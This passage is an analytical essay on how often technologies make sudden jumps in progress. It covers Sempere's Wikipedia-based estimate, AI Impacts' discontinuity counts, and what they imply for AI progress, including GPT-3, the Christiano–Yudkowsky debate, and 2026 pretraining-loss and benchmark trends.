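A better test would start from technologies that nobody had picked for their jumps. Nuño Sempere, who had already investigated jumps in ship size and in the time needed to travel round the world, attempted one in *Added techprior database* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, read about each one, and recorded whether it had plausibly made a jump and, if so, how big.

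He marked 12 of the 50, or 24 per cent, as having made a big jump: aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He judged that another 9 had made a medium jump and 11 a small one, and thought the remaining 18 had probably made none.

The editors who compiled the list were presumably not thinking about jumps, since it includes candles, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines, which do not work and so have made no progress. They might, however, have favored technologies that were well known or familiar to English speakers.

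The method's weakness is that Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article and used his own sense of whether progress had been sudden, without fitting a trend. He remarks in the database that chromatography and bladed weapons are fields "pretty unknown" to him, and that his sense of how good oscilloscopes were at each date feels thin. He also suspected that his interest in jumps would lead him to see too many, and suggested averaging several people's judgments. But his method could include technologies without good numbers, which AI Impacts' method could not.

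The two projects also count jumps differently. In the database, three of the twelve big jumps (nuclear technology, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction) come at the beginning of the technology. AI Impacts needs at least two earlier data points to score a jump, so it can count a new invention only as a jump in an older, broader measure. For example, it compared nuclear weapons with earlier explosives.

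To make the results comparable, he assumed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would prove large and robust under closer study. That gives 4 of 50 technologies, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to about 10 per cent. He thought the robustness test was too strict because it had excluded printing.

He then estimated a yearly rate for the technologies that do jump. Based on the time since each technology was first mentioned, the average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.001 jumps a year. He considered this misleading because printing, aluminium and others have histories going back thousands of years in which little happened. When he left out printing and counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, the average wait was 88 years, a rate of roughly 1 per cent a year.

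Multiplying a 10 per cent chance that a technology is the kind that makes big jumps by a 1 per cent chance of a jump each year gives 0.1 per cent a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The match is partly luck, because leaving out all the years after a technology's first big jump raises the 1 per cent figure, while including long stretches before 1750 lowers AI Impacts' average.

### How the candidates were filtered

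One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that 10 per cent seemed reasonable but might be too high. The researcher explained that a technology reached the list of large robust cases in four steps. Someone first had to suggest that it might have jumped. It then had to look promising after a little research and show more than ten years of unexpected progress once the researchers had data. Finally, the jump had to be large and not very sensitive to the method. The 32 per cent is the share of promising candidates that passed the last two steps. Sempere's exercise roughly estimates the share of all technologies that would become promising candidates.

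On that reading, the 24 per cent is a share of the 32 per cent, so multiplying them gives an estimate of just under 8 per cent for technologies in general.

The researcher also compared the eight technologies that both projects had covered. Sempere had marked seven as plausibly having a big jump and the eighth as possibly having a medium one. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. Three out of seven is 43 per cent, which would raise the estimate for all technologies to about 10 per cent. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to tell the two figures apart. If the true rate were 32 per cent, finding two discontinuities in eight cases would be almost as likely as finding three, at 28 and 27 per cent.

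The researcher thought the estimate was too high because entries such as robotics each cover a great many technologies. Even if jumps are rare, most fields that broad should contain at least one, so a single technology within such a field would be much less likely to jump than the field as a whole.

Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries. Big jumps were equally common in both groups, at 24 per cent (5 of 21 broad entries and 7 of 29 narrow ones). Medium jumps did fit the researcher's argument, with 29 per cent of broad entries against 10 per cent of narrow ones. Sempere again relied on his own judgment to divide the entries, and with so few of them, he could easily have missed a real difference in the rate of big jumps.

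## What do these cases say about sudden progress in AI?

AI Impacts began to apply its findings to AI before it had finished the case studies. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers how likely a jump is near the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. AI Impacts called the base rate of jumps across all technologies "extremely low" and was not convinced by any argument that AI is more likely to jump, though it considered the question open.

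At that point they had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. By April 2020 they had counted 63 events, 15 of them robust, and Grace had concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. The count rose partly because a more systematic method picked up many jumps that nobody would notice on a graph. Even so, "extremely low" is too strong for the later results.

Sempere's estimate for AI was higher. He put the chance that AI is the kind of technology that jumps at about 30 per cent, up from his figure of about 10 per cent for technologies in general. If AI is that kind, he put the yearly chance of a large robust jump at perhaps 2 per cent. Together these give about a 5.5 per cent chance of such a jump within ten years, compared with 1 per cent for a typical technology. Sempere said he had not made the adjustment for AI in a principled way and might change it a lot after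 more thought. He also suggested that the estimate might hold only while humans do the research.

His figures cover a jump at any time in AI's development. A jump just as AI reaches human level is more specific, so its starting probability should be lower unless jumps are more likely at that point.

Sempere made his adjustment partly because he thought GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was "maybe" a discontinuity. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest earlier language model, introduced by Microsoft four months before, had 17 billion, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year before that. A new calculation with AI Impacts' formula puts GPT-3 almost ten years ahead of a linear trend through the two earlier models, but only about eight months ahead of an exponential one. The exponential trend is more sensible because model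 sizes had been multiplying. Critics of the adjustment also noted that GPT-3's accuracy at predicting text had followed a known trend.

### Some kinds of measure jump more than others

The number of parameters in an AI model is a measure of size, and measures of size jumped often in the historical data. AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by what they measured. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, was useful but far from the whole purpose of the work. A "performance proxy", such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, came close to that purpose. The group also separated products from technical quantities such as particle energy in an accelerator.

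| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other kinds | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

Bridge span is a product feature by these definitions, because the purpose of a bridge is to carry traffic across and a long main span is only one way to do that. Bridge span had eight discontinuities, four of them large, so it jumped more often than the average product feature.

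The difference probably arises because builders can improve one feature by giving up something else. The Paris Gun's builders gave up accuracy and destructive power to gain range. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its holds were never full and it lost money for years. A measure of overall performance would have reflected those drawbacks.

The difference is less certain than it looks in the table. Only six trends measured product performance. Even if such trends had large jumps as often as the technical features did, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the six had one. The product features also overlap. Two measures of ship size and four of structure height probably account for at least half of the 73 discontinuities in that class.

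Many AI measures are more like measures of performance than of size. AI Impacts studied two, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that Grace found a 2008 point four years ahead of trend "eye-catching". The other was the error rate in ImageNet, an image-labelling contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two years of earlier results. Both cases are weak evidence about the language models that came later.

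The choice of measure still matters for current AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures "time horizons", the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The real-work figure at OpenAI also grew more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations had implied. A jump on a benchmark could therefore be much smaller in ordinary work.

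### Is AI a special case?

The best-known reason to expect a jump is that AI could help improve AI, so that each advance would make the next one faster. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough or long enough to transform the world. It said that a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its view. Such a loop need not produce a discontinuity, because each step might be only slightly faster than the last.

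Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, which someone could discover in a single step. The group answered that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are still rare. Some people cite human evolution as evidence for such a step, since humans achieved far more than other apes after a fairly small change in the brain. But evolution was not selecting for skill in physics or engineering, and much of human success may come from language and shared knowledge.

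The ease of copying AI systems is a weaker argument for sudden progress. Once a developer has built one advanced system, it can run many copies, but the same is true of all software. The copies normally replace a program that was only slightly worse, so copying can enlarge a jump that has already happened but cannot cause one.

The historical cases give more support to the argument that AI progress could be sudden because machines' skills are uneven. A self-driving car must be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a human driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Cyclists' safety could then jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replied that one kind of system often replaces another, yet large jumps are rare, and that people can use a machine for part of a job before it can do the whole job.

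Two of the ten large robust events nevertheless followed this pattern. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. Missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots to get across. The first one that could cross therefore had to be many times faster than any aeroplane. Grace noted that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. For AI, this suggests tracking individual skills as well as when a system can do a whole job.

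### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, a co-founder of AI Impacts, debated these questions in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI. Christiano expected mostly continuous progress. He reasoned that valuable things usually take a lot of work to make, that bigger prospective rewards attract more people to do that work, and that the more people have already searched a field, the less likely a small idea is to produce a huge improvement. He thought this pattern was especially strong in large industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

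Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said that Christiano's conclusion needed further assumptions, such as that advanced AI would cost $100 billion and that several groups would first invest $10 billion and get much of the benefit. Yudkowsky thought that 20 or 200 people were sometimes enough, and that a breakthrough did not always have predecessors that could do much of the same job.

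Rob Bensinger, who took part in the debate, defended a similar view by imagining someone in 1800 who learned that a future bomb would use entirely new physics and could destroy a city. That person could learn almost nothing from the history of boats and buildings about how much more destructive the bomb would be than earlier ones. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, would have started with a probability of about 5 per cent for an extreme outcome and changed it after learning about the new physics. He started with a similar probability for AI but saw no comparable reason to change it. He thought human-level intelligence deserved no more special treatment than the first bridge longer than ten metres.

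Their disagreement is largely about whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do. Evidence since then favors Shah on this point. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI as mostly using the results of one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. GPT-3 came from the same process. But that does not show that the process will produce abilities smoothly.

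Yudkowsky returned to this problem in November 2026, after OpenAI published a graph of how well its models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. The graph supports this claim. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so someone who watched only this measure would have missed the company's progress in that period. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that progress to later stages of training.

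A critic of Sempere's study objected more broadly that almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables. Epidemic cases can follow a smooth curve and still overwhelm a government. European ships improved gradually, but to the Aztecs the change was sudden. Sempere replied that he had not dismissed sudden changes in this way. He had counted radar as a big jump, despite its many intermediate versions, because it improved quickly enough to change the submarine war.

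A discontinuity score does not measure surprise. The George Washington Bridge was a large jump in span length, but anyone following its construction could expect it. People can also be unprepared for progress that follows a smooth trend if they are not watching it.

### Jumps in spending

Sempere's critics also distinguished sudden spending from sudden improvements in technique, because outsiders can often see large investments coming. One of them imagined a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects around 2020, which cost about $100 million. But the computing power used for leading AI systems was then growing so fast that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend.

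This result depends on the growth rate. A ten-thousandfold increase is about 13 doublings, so if computing power had doubled only once a year, the same project would have been about 13 years ahead. The calculation also doesn't show whether such a project would happen. Sudden spending contributed to several of the historical jumps, including nuclear weapons. According to Grace, the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives.

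### Scoring the latest AI data

AI Impacts' method can be applied to a current AI trend using OpenAI's graph of log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, for 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022). As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a model reads some text and assigns a probability to each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on code of its own that it had kept out of training.

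*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token had been rising by about 2 per cent a year and then rose at a rate of 17 per cent a year.

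Cotra and her colleagues did not calculate a discontinuity score. The following is a new calculation from their rates, for the nine months between the February break and the publication of their analysis in November:

- Fall in loss: 0.156 × 0.75 = 0.117.
- The fall in years at the old rate: 0.117 ÷ 0.022 = 5.3.
- Time that passed: 0.75 years.
- Years ahead of trend: 5.3 − 0.75 = 4.6.

This is less than half of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The figure is also generous, because it combines progress from several OpenAI models, while the method scores each record separately. To qualify, a single model would have to reduce the loss by more than 0.22, which is about 17 months of progress even at the new rate.

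Counting only records would probably lower the score further. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, so part of the recent fall in loss only brought OpenAI's models back to a level GPT-4.5 had already reached.

Slow progress before the break may also make it look larger than it was. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the fall was overdue. AI Impacts' formula would not correct for the delay, because it subtracts only the time since the last record. Earlier slow years lower the past rate of progress, which raises the score.

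The measurements are also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubted but did not rule out. OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. Kaplan (2026) also published a loss curve for Anthropic's models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

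Two broader indexes of general capability, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend and did not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which a test of predicting one token at a time would not capture.

ECI did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on each of four AI measures, judging them mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. On three measures, the curve that did best had a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer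 can easily check answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other work. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

By the time of Epoch AI's study in April 2026, the faster pace had lasted about a year and a half. This pace put the three measures 1.5 to 3 years ahead of their old trends, in addition to the lead from the one-off jump. To count as a ten-year discontinuity on ECI, the jump alone would have had to be about four times as large as all the progress between March 2022, when the data begin, and the first reasoning models.

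The trend for the whole industry can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that the blogger has continued to update, finds that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, it would be wrong to treat these as two successive doublings for the whole industry and conclude that progress had become four times as fast.

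### What a ten-year threshold misses

Many AI benchmarks are too new for a useful discontinuity score. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. There was no long trend before this rise, and so no past rate to compare it with.

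Future results on this index could not produce a ten-year discontinuity on a linear trend either. The score rose at about 36 percentage points a year. Even if the next system completed every project, it would gain only the remaining 59 points, which is less than two years of progress at that rate. Developers can replace a benchmark with a harder one, but that starts a new series. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

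The threshold is also slow to register a change of pace. If progress becomes *k* times as fast, the lead over the old trend is:

years ahead = (*k* − 1) × years at the new pace

If progress doubles in speed, it takes ten years to get ten years ahead of the old trend. If it becomes 7.1 times as fast, which is METR's figure, it takes about 20 months. Even then, no single record would be a discontinuity if the progress came in small steps. For example, growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity when it measured all the records against a linear trend.

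Sharp changes in pace may be at least as important as jumps, and the two often happened together. Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 whose growth rate changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest temperature for superconductivity, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before its large jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon after.

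Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it. Part of the link may come from the method, since the first record of a faster period can look like a jump from the old trend. Fast progress also does not always last. The Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a hundred years, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. After the George Washington Bridge, the span record rose by 699 feet within six years, but between 1937 and 1981 it grew by only 9.8 feet a year, more slowly than it had before 1929.
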